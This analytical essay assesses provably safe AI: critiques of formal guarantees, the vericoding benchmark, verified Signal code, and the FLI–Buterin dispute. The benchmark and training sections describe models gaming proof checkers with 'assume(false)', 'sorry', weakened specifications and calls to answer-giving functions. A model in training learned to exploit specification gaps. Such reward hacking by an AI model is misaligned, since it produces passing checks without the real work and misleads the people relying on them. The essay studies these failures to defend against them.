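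Tegmark and Omohundro saw part of this problem, since they asked for inspectable chips and secure supply chains. Their approach would still help, because people would need evidence only about the condition of some gates and chips, rather than about everything a powerful AI might do. But an AGI that can fool inspectors about its intentions might also fool them about a chip.

This is also a problem for the first line of the argument. If a guarantee is allowed to rest partly on inspections and measurements, other methods could also provide guarantees, though probably weaker ones. If it isn't, even proof can't guarantee the safety of anything physical, and there is no path to AGI that is controllable in the required sense.

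Later statements of the broader programme are more careful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that its approach may not be the only route "to achieving such guarantees". The alternative it had in mind was extracting readable decision rules from neural networks, which is close to part of Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan. So the 2024 paper still held that the world needs guarantees, and allowed only that there might be another way to get them. Ammann (2025) conceded more in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She defended the approach as worth serious investment, but wrote that it was not certain to succeed and was not a solution to all of AI risk.

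### Mars landers and viruses

Someone could reject the claim that provable safety is the only path and still think it will work. Dickson also doubts that it will work, at least for the near-term dangers people worry about most. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats are in the physical world.

Dickson's best example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They didn't prove that the landing would succeed, and a faulty transistor could still have ruined it. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50%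 to 40%.

Biology is much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software could refuse to produce anything not "provably safe for humans". Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating it in a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated than that one. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

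Even a perfect simulator would need data to start from. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about one-millionth the size of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would describe one person at one moment.

Some harms, such as Dickson's example of misinformation, are also hard to define. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people badly, but a rule against false images wouldn't catch it. To prohibit misleading images, a rule would need a model of what each viewer already believes. A chatbot's developer also can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech.

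These objections are strong against the 2023 paper's boldest promises, but they don't apply to every use of proof in biology. A commenter under Dickson's essay pointed out that the broader group had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Engineers wouldn't need to simulate a patient to prove this. The machine could refuse any order containing a sequence on a stored list, and they could prove that its software never lets a listed sequence through.

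The drawback is that the proof covers less. The machine would still make a dangerous virus that wasn't on the list, and a customer might order a listed one in two halves and join them. Engineers could also forbid shorter fragments and near matches, but that would block more legitimate work. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects, Hatfield-Dodds set an exercise that nobody there attempted: write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene editing and biosecurity.

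The main practical difficulty for provable safety seems to be that engineers can prove only narrow properties today, while people want a very broad one, that nobody comes to serious harm. Narrow proofs can still save lives by blocking easy routes to disaster. But the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario would then face a series of partial barriers, so the claim that provable infrastructure could stop them at every stage would be too strong.

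### Bounds that are true but useless

Ammann replies to Dickson that a model doesn't have to be either perfect or a mere estimate, because it can be right without being exact. For example, a model may predict that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees but leave open whether it will be 20 or 45. An engineer who only needs to prevent overheating at 60 can use that prediction without knowing the temperature of every part. Ammann calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. It doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions because it can cover a range of them.

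This is a good answer to Dickson's point about data, at least for machines. An engineer doesn't need to map every atom in a boiler to set a safe limit on its pressure. The risk is that the model allows for so many possibilities that it can't rule out any bad outcomes.

Omohundro himself gave an example of this in the discussion with Hatfield-Dodds. If a program calculates *x* − *x*, where *x* is somewhere between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0. But a simple method called interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of *x* as if they could differ. It calculates 0 − 1 for the lowest possible answer and 1 − 0 for the highest, which gives a range of −1 to 1. That range is correct but much too wide.

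The problem gets worse when calculations build on one another. If each layer of a neural network doubled the width of the interval, an initial uncertainty of one-billionth would grow to about 10²¹ after 100 layers. A critic in the discussion argued that bounds for real language models would become useless this way, and that tiny models on toy tasks already show the effect. He added that large models add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding errors slightly. An adversary who controlled that order might be able to steer the model.

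Omohundro replied that better methods track how quantities depend on each other, and that AI theorem provers could find much tighter bounds. If bounding a large network still proves unfruitful, he suggested requiring the network to produce a simple program with a proof of safety instead. An AI that can't do this, he wrote, "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The critic thought such a rule would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

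A related theorem, from Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, concerns AI systems that may decline to answer. Under strict definitions, no such system can always avoid false claims, be trusted to do so, and always reason at least as well as people. Tegmark and Omohundro don't need to trust the AI that writes the proofs, so the theorem doesn't refute their plan. But a gate that opens only for proven actions will similarly refuse some safe ones. Those refusals may matter little for a drone near a stadium, where the operator can take another route, but they may do great harm when a doctor or a general must act quickly.

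In case the model is wrong, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares its predictions with what happens. If they diverge, a more cautious backup system takes over. Her example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers trained it in a simulation that represented the contact between ball and rubber with three imaginary springs. They had no proof of how accurate the springs were, but a monitor could detect if the real ball behaved differently.

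One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea of useful sound models "risible", and argued that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second complaint is unfair, because a guarantee that holds under certain conditions is worth more if something checks those conditions. However, the backup needs time to act. It can stop a robot whose shots are drifting off target, but it may be too late if an AI has already released a virus or talked a guard into opening a door. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it, and limits on temperature don't help much with that. The sceptics' case gets stronger the more an AI deals with people directly.

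### Will AI do the hard part?

Goldhaber and Omohundro were optimistic mainly because they expected AI to do most of the work. In 2024 they wrote that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years. They therefore advised people to spend that time preparing specifications and models rather than building large systems with existing tools, because a job that took a software team a year might soon take an afternoon.

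Several readers were unconvinced. One, with a background in cryptography, said that researchers in that field had needed decades to define much simpler concepts than "safe against AI-driven attacks". Another estimated that replacing the world's vulnerable infrastructure would take five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. Omohundro agreed that the human response was the main uncertainty, and suspected that big changes wouldn't come until AI had caused disasters.

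Dickson predicted more specifically that AI would help with proving theorems, but he saw much less evidence that it would soon help with describing the physical world or deciding what counts as harm. So far, events fit both his view and the optimists'. The optimists were right about proving. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that machine-checkable proofs now accompany many of the most exciting results in mathematics. But it also warns that such proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that human experts often have to check the statement. It contrasts this with the attack on HAWK, which anyone can check by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret key.

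AI may also become good at modelling and specification. Dickson argued that human-level AI wouldn't be enough, since human experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems with limited success. But Dickson underestimated what thousands of fast copies could do, especially in engineering, where the rules are already written down in manuals. The argument is more persuasive for biology, where progress often has to wait for experiments.

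### The bet on a lock

The wager over a provably unpickable lock was an attempt to test the dispute on something small. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and the co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* who took the bet, probably Goldhaber, agreed. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against the co-author's $1,000, on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has a formally verified design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if nobody has made three matching copies.
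- If the lock passes that test, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. They get the design in advance. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and the co-author wins if credible attempts fail.
- The design must allow for at least a thousand different keys that are all secure against picking.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.
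- The team that runs LessWrong settles disputes.

Leaving aside the last two conditions, the co-author breaks even if the chance of success is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so accepting the bet didn't require much confidence in the lock. The co-author later put the chance below 10%, which would make the bet roughly fair or worse for them.

The participants were arguing about the specification before anyone had designed anything. One asked whether a motorised key with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Another thought that defining "pick a lock" well was a large part of the challenge, and that an arbiter should judge the definition afterwards. Omohundro accepted that any formal security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. For the most important infrastructure, he wanted that class to include any agent that obeys the laws of physics. No mechanical lock could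 meet that standard, because such an agent could use a drill.

The bet was still open in early December 2026, with the first deadline on the 31st. No qualifying design appears in the discussion, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win. That would be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, since it appears that nobody seriously tried to make one. It would be better evidence about how far the physical side of the plan has come. The plan calls for proofs about drones, chip factories and DNA synthesisers, but three years after the only-path claim there is still no proof for a lock, which has a few moving parts and one simple job.

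## What the funded research has shown

Nobody has built the unpickable lock, but the software side of the plan has progressed much faster. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which spent at most $1.31 million in 2023 and 2024, has focused its software work on whether AI can write programs together with proofs that they are correct. Its researchers began with short exercises and then moved to the code behind a real messaging app.

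### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, eight researchers at the foundation and five at MIT, including Tegmark, released what was then the largest test of vericoding, in which an AI writes both a program and its proof. The test, by Bursuc and colleagues, contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

The researchers took some tasks from existing collections of verified programs, deleting the programs and proofs to leave gaps for the models to fill. Other tasks started as programming exercises or documentation for mathematical software, so a language model had to write the formal version first. A model then translated specifications from one language into another, using error messages from the verification tools to correct its mistakes. To catch translations that had lost their content, for example by reducing a demanding requirement to "true", the researchers had a language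 model compare each one with its original.

Of the original 12,504 specifications, 10,868 (87%) remained after the removal of files that didn't compile or failed other quality checks. The paper describes 6,174 of the original specifications as new, but that figure includes translations of existing tasks. The models had probably seen many of the underlying exercises in training, though not in the same language.

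Each of nine models had five attempts at each task, or ten for a set of 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. After a failure, the model received the error messages and could change both the program and the proof.

A model can also pass without solving the task by getting around the checker. In Dafny or Verus it can write `assume(false)`, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. In Lean it can leave the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. It can also weaken the specification until it requires nothing. The researchers' software looked for these tricks and could block changes to the specification. They also prepared for a model that would open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, making the checker skip the specification in between, but no model did this.

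Some specifications contained the answer, which was harder to prevent. If a specification defines a function that computes the right result, the model can call that function. In Dafny and Verus, the researchers reduced the problem by marking some functions as available to the proof but not to the running program.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications built | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
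| Left after quality checks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |
| Best single model | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | GPT-5, 30.9% | GPT-5, 17.9% |
| Nine models pooled | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The pooled figure counts a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. Pooling is sensible when a checker rejects every bad proof, because a user can run all nine models and keep whatever passes. But it takes up to 45 attempts per task, and the pooled figure doesn't measure how good any one model is.

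The models' results differ between languages partly because the tools differ. Dafny and Verus pass routine logic to an automatic solver, while Lean requires the prover to write out more of the steps. Verus also treats numbers as a machine stores them, so a proof must show that no result is too large for the space available. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did worse in Lean mainly because they were trained on far more Lean mathematics than Lean proofs about software.

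The 27% Lean rate excludes 4,006 tasks from one collection because their specifications are weaker and easier to satisfy trivially. The pool solved 41.8% of those tasks, so including them would have raised the rate to about 36%.

Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and many involve a single function. Success fell as solutions got longer. The models usually wrote the program with little trouble but struggled with the proof. They did especially badly on arithmetic with large numbers, which cryptography depends on. With ten attempts each, the nine models together solved 48% of these arithmetic tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

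### The rise from 68% to 96%

The paper also has new results for DafnyBench, the easier test in which a model only supplies hints for existing programs. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark said success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year "thanks to LLM progress". The paper's abstract gives the same two numbers.

The 68% is the score of the best single model in June 2024, while the 96% is the pooled score of the later models. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, so 7 points of the apparent 28-point rise come from pooling.

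The difference looks larger when measured in failures. Going from 68% to 89% cuts failures from 32 in every 100 tasks to 11, or by about two-thirds, while going from 68% to 96% would cut them to 4, or by seven-eighths. The improvement was impressive either way, and later models have improved further, but the single-model figures are the better starting point for projecting the trend.

### What a hundred valid proofs are worth

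Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of the successful answers, five for each combination of language and source. The proofs were valid, but roughly 9% of the sampled answers had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that translated the original poorly.

Suppose someone has 100 programs from this benchmark, each with a proof that the checker accepts. On these figures:

- about 76 of them do what the author of the task wanted;
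- about 9 meet a specification that asks for too little, like the sorting specification that an empty list could satisfy;
- about 15 meet a specification that changed its meaning in translation.

The checker can't separate the groups, because all 100 proofs pass. Someone has to read the specifications and compare them with what the author meant. The models couldn't have done this in the main experiment, because they received only the formal text. When a specification allowed a trivial program, they correctly supplied one.

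If a larger system depended on ten such specifications, and the faults occurred independently, the chance that all ten were right would be 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. This shows how quickly moderate error rates compound when nobody reads the specifications. It is not a forecast for real projects, because people designing a safety system would write their specifications much more carefully than a program that mass-produces exercises does.

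The percentages are also rough. The sample can't have included more than about 125 answers, so the margin of error on the combined 24% is around eight percentage points. The sample also gave small sources as much weight as large ones. The faults were unevenly spread: Verus had many weak specifications because of bad translations, while in Dafny the reviewers found little wrong apart from trivial solutions to weak specifications. Multiplying Dafny's 82% by 0.76 would therefore not give its true score.

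### Training a model against the checker

Max Tan, who co-wrote the benchmark, examined the effects of weak specifications on a model's training in his MIT master's thesis of May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, which Tegmark supervised. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Tan used the Dafny verifier to determine the reward.

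In the first results, the average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but when Tan read some of the answers, he found that the model had earned some rewards without solving the tasks. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, required only that the result be zero or more, so the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, but the specification included a function that calculated this area, so the model called that function.

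The checker had worked as intended in both cases. During training, the model had learned to exploit the gap between the specification and its purpose, without anyone telling it to cheat. Tegmark and Omohundro's design relies on a checker that no prover can fool, and this experiment doesn't undermine that premise. But it is direct evidence that optimising an AI against a checker leads it to exploit gaps in the specification instead.

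Tan then had a stronger language model grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark. He kept the 1,149 (49%) that weren't too easy and whose specifications matched the intended task without giving away too much of the answer. This filter was stricter than the earlier inspection, so the two figures aren't comparable, but the result suggests that models earned many of their successes on the benchmark too easily.

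On the cleaned tasks, the thesis reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but this too compares unlike things, as Tan acknowledges. The lower figure is the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model after one attempt, and the higher one is the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model with up to four attempts. A fairer comparison is the larger model before and after training, which went from 5.4% to 31.1%. Even after training, it rarely corrected a failed attempt. In the logged validation runs, 87 of its 90 successes came on the first attempt.

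Other researchers now look for the same faults. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on failures in AI-written verified code, cites a system called AxDafny that checks for missing requirements, trivially true requirements and ways of bypassing the proof. AxDafny then uses a language model to look for other kinds of cheating. This last check helps, but it replaces part of a mathematical guarantee with a language model's judgement.

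### Newer scores

Tan's thesis also has newer results for VERINA, a set of Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark. In September 2025, the best single model solved 15.3% of the tasks and the pool of models solved 25.4%. By May 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 117 of 187 tasks, or 62.6%, with five rounds of correction. The single-model score roughly quadrupled in eight months, though the set-up wasn't identical.

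An elaborate system then solved 7 of 42 tasks that simpler methods had missed, at a cost of almost $43 per task solved. It broke each problem into smaller ones, proved these separately and combined the results.

AI has also proved properties of larger programs. In *Why Lean?*, De Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The Lean version passed the library's tests. The AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for every compression level and any file under a gigabyte.

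This is much closer to useful software than an exercise about cowbells. But a program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy the same theorem, so the library's tests are still useful.

### Signal Shot

In April 2026 the foundation, the messaging organisation Signal and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a project to verify both the Signal protocol and the Rust code that implements it. The protocol is the set of rules two phones use to agree on secret keys and exchange encrypted messages. WhatsApp and Google Messages use it too, so a serious flaw would affect a large share of the world's private conversations. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 list of good places to start also included private messages that an AI can't read.

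Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) calls the project "a challenge to the community". Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes it as a programme that funds the proof. Both companies say they intend to take part. The foundation's public accounts end in 2024, so they don't show what it is paying. At the launch, Tegmark listed collaborators from Microsoft, Google, Stanford, Berkeley, RAND and several other institutions.

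The plan has these stages:

| Stage | What the team proves |
|---|---|
| 1A: protocols | The rules keep messages secret from a defined attacker, assuming that both phones follow them |
| 1B: functions | Individual pieces of Rust code calculate what their specifications require |
| 2: bridge | The code follows the rules from stage 1A |
| 3A and 3B: sessions and composition | The code manages conversations correctly, and the separate protocols remain secure when combined |

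Stage 2 is essential because an app can be insecure even when the first two results hold. It might use a correct multiplication routine on the wrong numbers, or skip a step of a secure protocol.

In stage 1B, a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. As in the foundation's other work, people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. People also review the proofs for readability, ease of maintenance and speed, because someone will have to repair them as Signal's engineers keep changing the code.

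The best indication of progress comes from curve25519-dalek, a library for the arithmetic behind Signal's encryption. The Beneficial AI Foundation had started verifying it before the launch. Tan built 190 test problems from the foundation's Lean proofs for the library. Each problem came with a complete reference proof, so the project had proved at least 190 main theorems about the code by May 2026. Those proofs depend on Aeneas translating the code correctly. The foundation also sometimes modifies the Rust source so that Aeneas can handle it, and records each change.

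Much more work remained on Signal's own code. In its launch slides, the foundation showed maps of functions in the main library and asked the audience to "help us fill out specs and proofs". In his talk the year before, Tegmark had said that Signal would be the first formally verified messaging app. That remains a goal, as the proofs still cover far less than the whole app.

Tan's test problems also showed that real code was much harder than exercises. On a sample of 30, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 3 without Lean tools and 5 (17%) with them. The elaborate system that had helped on VERINA solved only 2 in an unfinished run, and often used its budget splitting problems into parts that didn't lead to a solution.

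### Google's proof

That 17% was soon out of date. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (September 2026) describes AI agents that used the same translation tool on other cryptographic code. They produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, verifying 100,000 lines of Rust would cost $300,000, which a large company could easily afford for important code.

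In November, Google DeepMind went much further, with proofs about Signal itself. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs cover how two phones set up a secure conversation and how they keep changing their keys so that a stolen key exposes as little as possible. The proofs also connect these security properties to the unmodified library, which is the goal of Signal Shot's second stage.

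The proofs also extend to machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated the program.

The work took four weeks. According to DeepMind's account, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI was therefore already helping to write specifications, a task the foundation's slides had assigned to people seven months earlier. The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities. To check that the method could find real ones, the team restored two old bugs in test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each broke a security theorem.

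Lean checks the six million lines, so nobody has to read them. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines (about 0.4% of the total) of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. Reading those once would take about 72 hours at ten seconds a line. Tegmark's 300-line proof checker is therefore only a small part of what people have to trust.

The proofs cover only part of Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team verified a small command-line program linked to Signal's library, not the phone app. The work excluded group chats, Signal's servers and key generation, according to the news report *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). The main security proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers and assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. A more abstract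 proof covers the secrecy of the initial handshake against a future quantum computer. The proofs don't protect a user whose phone has spyware that reads the screen.

This success is the best evidence so far that the software part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is practical, but it is a little awkward for the donors because it came from one of the world's richest companies, using its own models. The foundation chose the same target earlier and helped build a community around it. One Google engineer, Samuel Schlesinger, was on Signal Shot's list of collaborators in April and seems to be among DeepMind's authors, but it is unclear how much the two projects shared. The foundation's money may have sped up the field, but the capability would very probably have arrived without it.

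### Turning a network into a program

All this work starts with a specification that people understand. The 2023 plan also requires the harder step of turning what a neural network has learned into verified software that can replace the network.

The main experiment on extracting programs from trained neural networks is still a 2024 study by Michaud and colleagues, whose method recovered a program for binary addition. They trained small recurrent networks, which read an input one piece at a time and update an internal state after each piece. Their method tries to label those states with whole numbers, which turns the network into a table giving the next state and the output for each state and input. It then searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table and writes it as Python.

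The extraction method solved 32 of 62 tasks, while GPT-4, which tried to write the programs directly, solved 30. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 missed, so together they solved 43. This was an achievement because the method had no human-written code to copy from. But it failed on almost half the tasks, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that small networks could learn.

No published successor seems to do the same for a large language model. A bigger network would have far more internal states, and there may be no short formula for them. Tegmark hopes that the algorithms in a language model are a small part that researchers can separate from its stored facts, but no one has tested this at that scale.

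The other route is to ask an AI to write down what it has learned. The vericoding results give this some support, since a model that writes a correct sorting program has written down how to sort. But sorting was already in textbooks, and the results don't show that a model can do the same for skills nobody has ever written down, which are the ones that matter for replacing neural networks.

They also do not test Tegmark's conjecture that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. To test it, researchers could take skills that several networks have, extract a program for each skill from each network, and measure how much of the network's performance the program keeps. If the conjecture is right, programs extracted from stronger networks should keep more of that performance.

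Even if a network could be exported perfectly to a program, it would be hard to prove that the program is correct. Suppose a network that finds tumours in X-rays writes a program that does so equally well. The program should return "yes" exactly when the patient has a tumour, but nobody knows how to state that condition in terms of an image's pixels. People could prove that the program always finishes and never leaks the patient's data. They could also prove that it agrees with the network, but then it would share the network's mistakes.

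Tegmark's example of an algorithm for steering a rocket suits the plan much better. Engineers can state where the rocket has to go, how much fuel it has and which forces act on it, and then check the algorithm against those requirements. So extraction looks most promising for control and calculation, where people can say what a right answer is without knowing how to find it, and least promising for perception and judgement, which are a large part of why people use neural networks.

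### The forecast about proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would become good at finding proofs. In August 2025, the AI system Seed-Prover solved just over half of PutnamBench, a collection of university-level competition problems. A later version solved nearly 88%, according to Tan's thesis, which also describes how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and checked the proofs in Lean. In September 2026, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* treated it as established that AI models prove and disprove open conjectures with Lean's support.

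This matters because the standard objection to the plan was once that proofs took too much work to find. In published projects, verified software has often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, and large projects have taken experts years. That objection is now much weaker, and it has nearly disappeared for cryptographic code.

However, AI has an advantage in mathematics that it lacks in most software, because a famous conjecture usually has a short statement whose meaning mathematicians settled long ago. Formalising such a statement can still be slow. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean, a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of a key intermediate result. AI can now draft such statements, but de Moura argues that a human must still read each one and confirm "yes, this is what I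 meant".

### The missing parts

DeepMind's proof assumes that the chip carries out every instruction as the trusted rules describe, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that also covers the chip, even when someone tampers with it. The foundation's software projects don't deal with this.

No one has demonstrated provable contracts for physical actions, either. A modest test would put a capable AI in charge of a drone on a closed range, reward it for entering a forbidden zone, and let it fly only routes it can prove will avoid that zone. If the drone stayed out, researchers would learn that the proof-checking gate, the map and the wind model can work together against an AI that is trying to get past them, which the results on Signal and the benchmark cannot establish.

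The specifications are about lists, numbers and keys. None describes what an AI may do to people, so the research doesn't yet cover the rules that the bioterrorism scenario depends on, such as "safe for humans".

Signal's users benefit from the proofs because Signal gives them the verified code. An attacker can still run any program on their own computer, and the 2023 plan could prevent that only by changing chips worldwide.

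## The patrons' disagreement over proof, prohibition and open technology

If the 2023 plan needs new chips worldwide, somebody has to make them compulsory, and the funders disagree about that. The Future of Life Institute wants governments to prohibit the most dangerous AI. Buterin, whose 2021 gift paid for most of the Institute's endowment, publicly distanced himself from its campaigning in March 2026. He funds open technology that people can use to defend themselves. He and Tegmark are both enthusiastic about formal verification, so they disagree mainly about whether anyone should have the power to require proofs.

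### What the Institute campaigns for

In March 2023 the Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

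The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for AI systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard for a criminal conviction, which a jury can reach by weighing evidence. In a paper less than six months later, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called for mathematical proof instead. The letter also called for the pause to be "verifiable", but this meant that outsiders could check whether the laboratories had stopped, not that software would be proved safe.

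Aguirre (2025) gave a much more detailed plan in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues against building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and in favour of tools that lack at least one of the three. He proposes official accounting of large-scale computing, hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety rules that get tougher as systems become more capable. The caps are 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one.

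Officials enforcing these caps would have to verify how much computing a company had done, which is much easier than verifying what the resulting AI will do. A developer could offer a proof as evidence under the safety rules, but a system above the cap would be illegal even with a perfect proof.

The Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A proof could help scientists reach that consensus, but they could also reach it through experiments and argument. Tegmark and Omohundro had warned that a superintelligence could manipulate this kind of expert opinion. No proof could secure public buy-in, since people might reasonably reject a safe superintelligence that took their jobs.

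The Institute's main campaigns therefore treat proof as neither necessary nor sufficient for going ahead. They are still compatible with Tegmark's research, because someone who believes that only proof gives control, and that the proofs are years away, has a strong reason to want a prohibition in the meantime.

### Buterin's statement of March 2026

Buterin explained his position in a long post on X on 13 March 2026. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* recounts that the creators of Shiba Inu had sent him half of their tokens to promote the coin, and that the paper value soon passed $1 billion. He expected the bubble to burst, so he hurried to sell some tokens and donate the proceeds. He then gave half of the remaining tokens to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India, and half to the Institute.

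Buterin assumed that the Institute would be able to cash out only $10–25 million of its share, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. It cashed out about $500 million, 20 to 50 times as much. So Buterin chose to support the Institute, but not on anything like this scale.

He says the Institute showed him a "comprehensive roadmap" in 2021. It covered the major existential risks, including biology, nuclear weapons and AI, along with work to promote peace and to help people find out the truth when others are trying to mislead them. In his view, the Institute has since turned to cultural and political action, which differs from his own approach. He says the Institute's reasons are that AGI has transformed the situation since 2021 and that somebody has to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets.

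The Institute's record partly supports Buterin. Its communications spending nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, and its recent grants have gone mostly to governance and public engagement. But the Institute already campaigned before his gift. It had released *Slaughterbots* and organised the Asilomar principles years earlier. It also kept to parts of the roadmap, with grants for research on nuclear war and $8.3 million for Tegmark's news project. The Institute therefore mainly changed its emphasis and scale, and Buterin's own gift made the larger scale possible.

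The Institute also has a serious reason for the change, since a charity that only funds research leaves AI companies unopposed if they spend heavily to prevent regulation. Buterin answers that large political campaigns backed by "big money pools" can have unintended results and provoke a backlash. He fears that they will "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it.

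His example is biosafety. He describes the Institute's main approach as putting guards into AI models and the machines that synthesise biological material, so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. He expects the following to happen:

1. People get around the guards by tricking the models or retraining them.
2. Supporters of the guards conclude that they must ban open-source AI, because anyone can retrain an open model.
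3. They then back one "good-guy" company to dominate the world and stop everyone else from catching up.

Approaches like this, he wrote, "make the rest of the world your enemy".

The Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no exception for a trusted company, so it isn't asking for the last step. But Buterin's argument is about where a policy leads once its first version fails, and supporters of a ban might not control what governments did with it. A government could easily accept that superintelligence is dangerous and therefore decide to build it before its rivals do.

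Buterin has not broken with the Institute completely. In the same post, he praised the "Pro-Human AI Declaration", a recent Institute-backed statement about keeping humans in charge and preventing AI from concentrating power, as a "very good philosophical path forward".

### The tools Buterin pays for

Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc". The "d" stands for several words, including "decentralized", "democratic" and "defensive", and "acc" stands for "acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority.

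In his March statement, Buterin cited about $40 million in recent funding. CryptoPotato says this money was for research on secure hardware and systems that improve privacy and cybersecurity. A version of the story on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says it was split among air filtration, pandemic detection and secure hardware, with hardware getting a large portion. In January 2026, Buterin had set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, for open and verifiable software and hardware. The ether was worth a little over $40 million at the time, so the two announcements may well describe the same money.

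On either account, Buterin has committed far more to secure hardware and related defences than the Beneficial AI Foundation spent in total in 2023 and 2024. It is unclear how much of that money pays for formal verification. The Ethereum Foundation, not Buterin, funds a $20 million programme to verify software that Ethereum will depend on.

Buterin is keen on formal verification. In May 2026 he wrote that he had "a much more optimistic take" than the many people who think AI will find so many bugs that secure software becomes impossible, and that AI-assisted formal verification was a major reason (EtherWorld, *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*). The essay he was announcing (Buterin, 2026, in *Vitalik*) describes how AI could write very fast code that no human can easily read, along with a proof that it behaves exactly like a slower, readable version. People would check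 the readable version and run the fast one. Like the Beneficial AI Foundation, he uses Signal as an example of software worth verifying.

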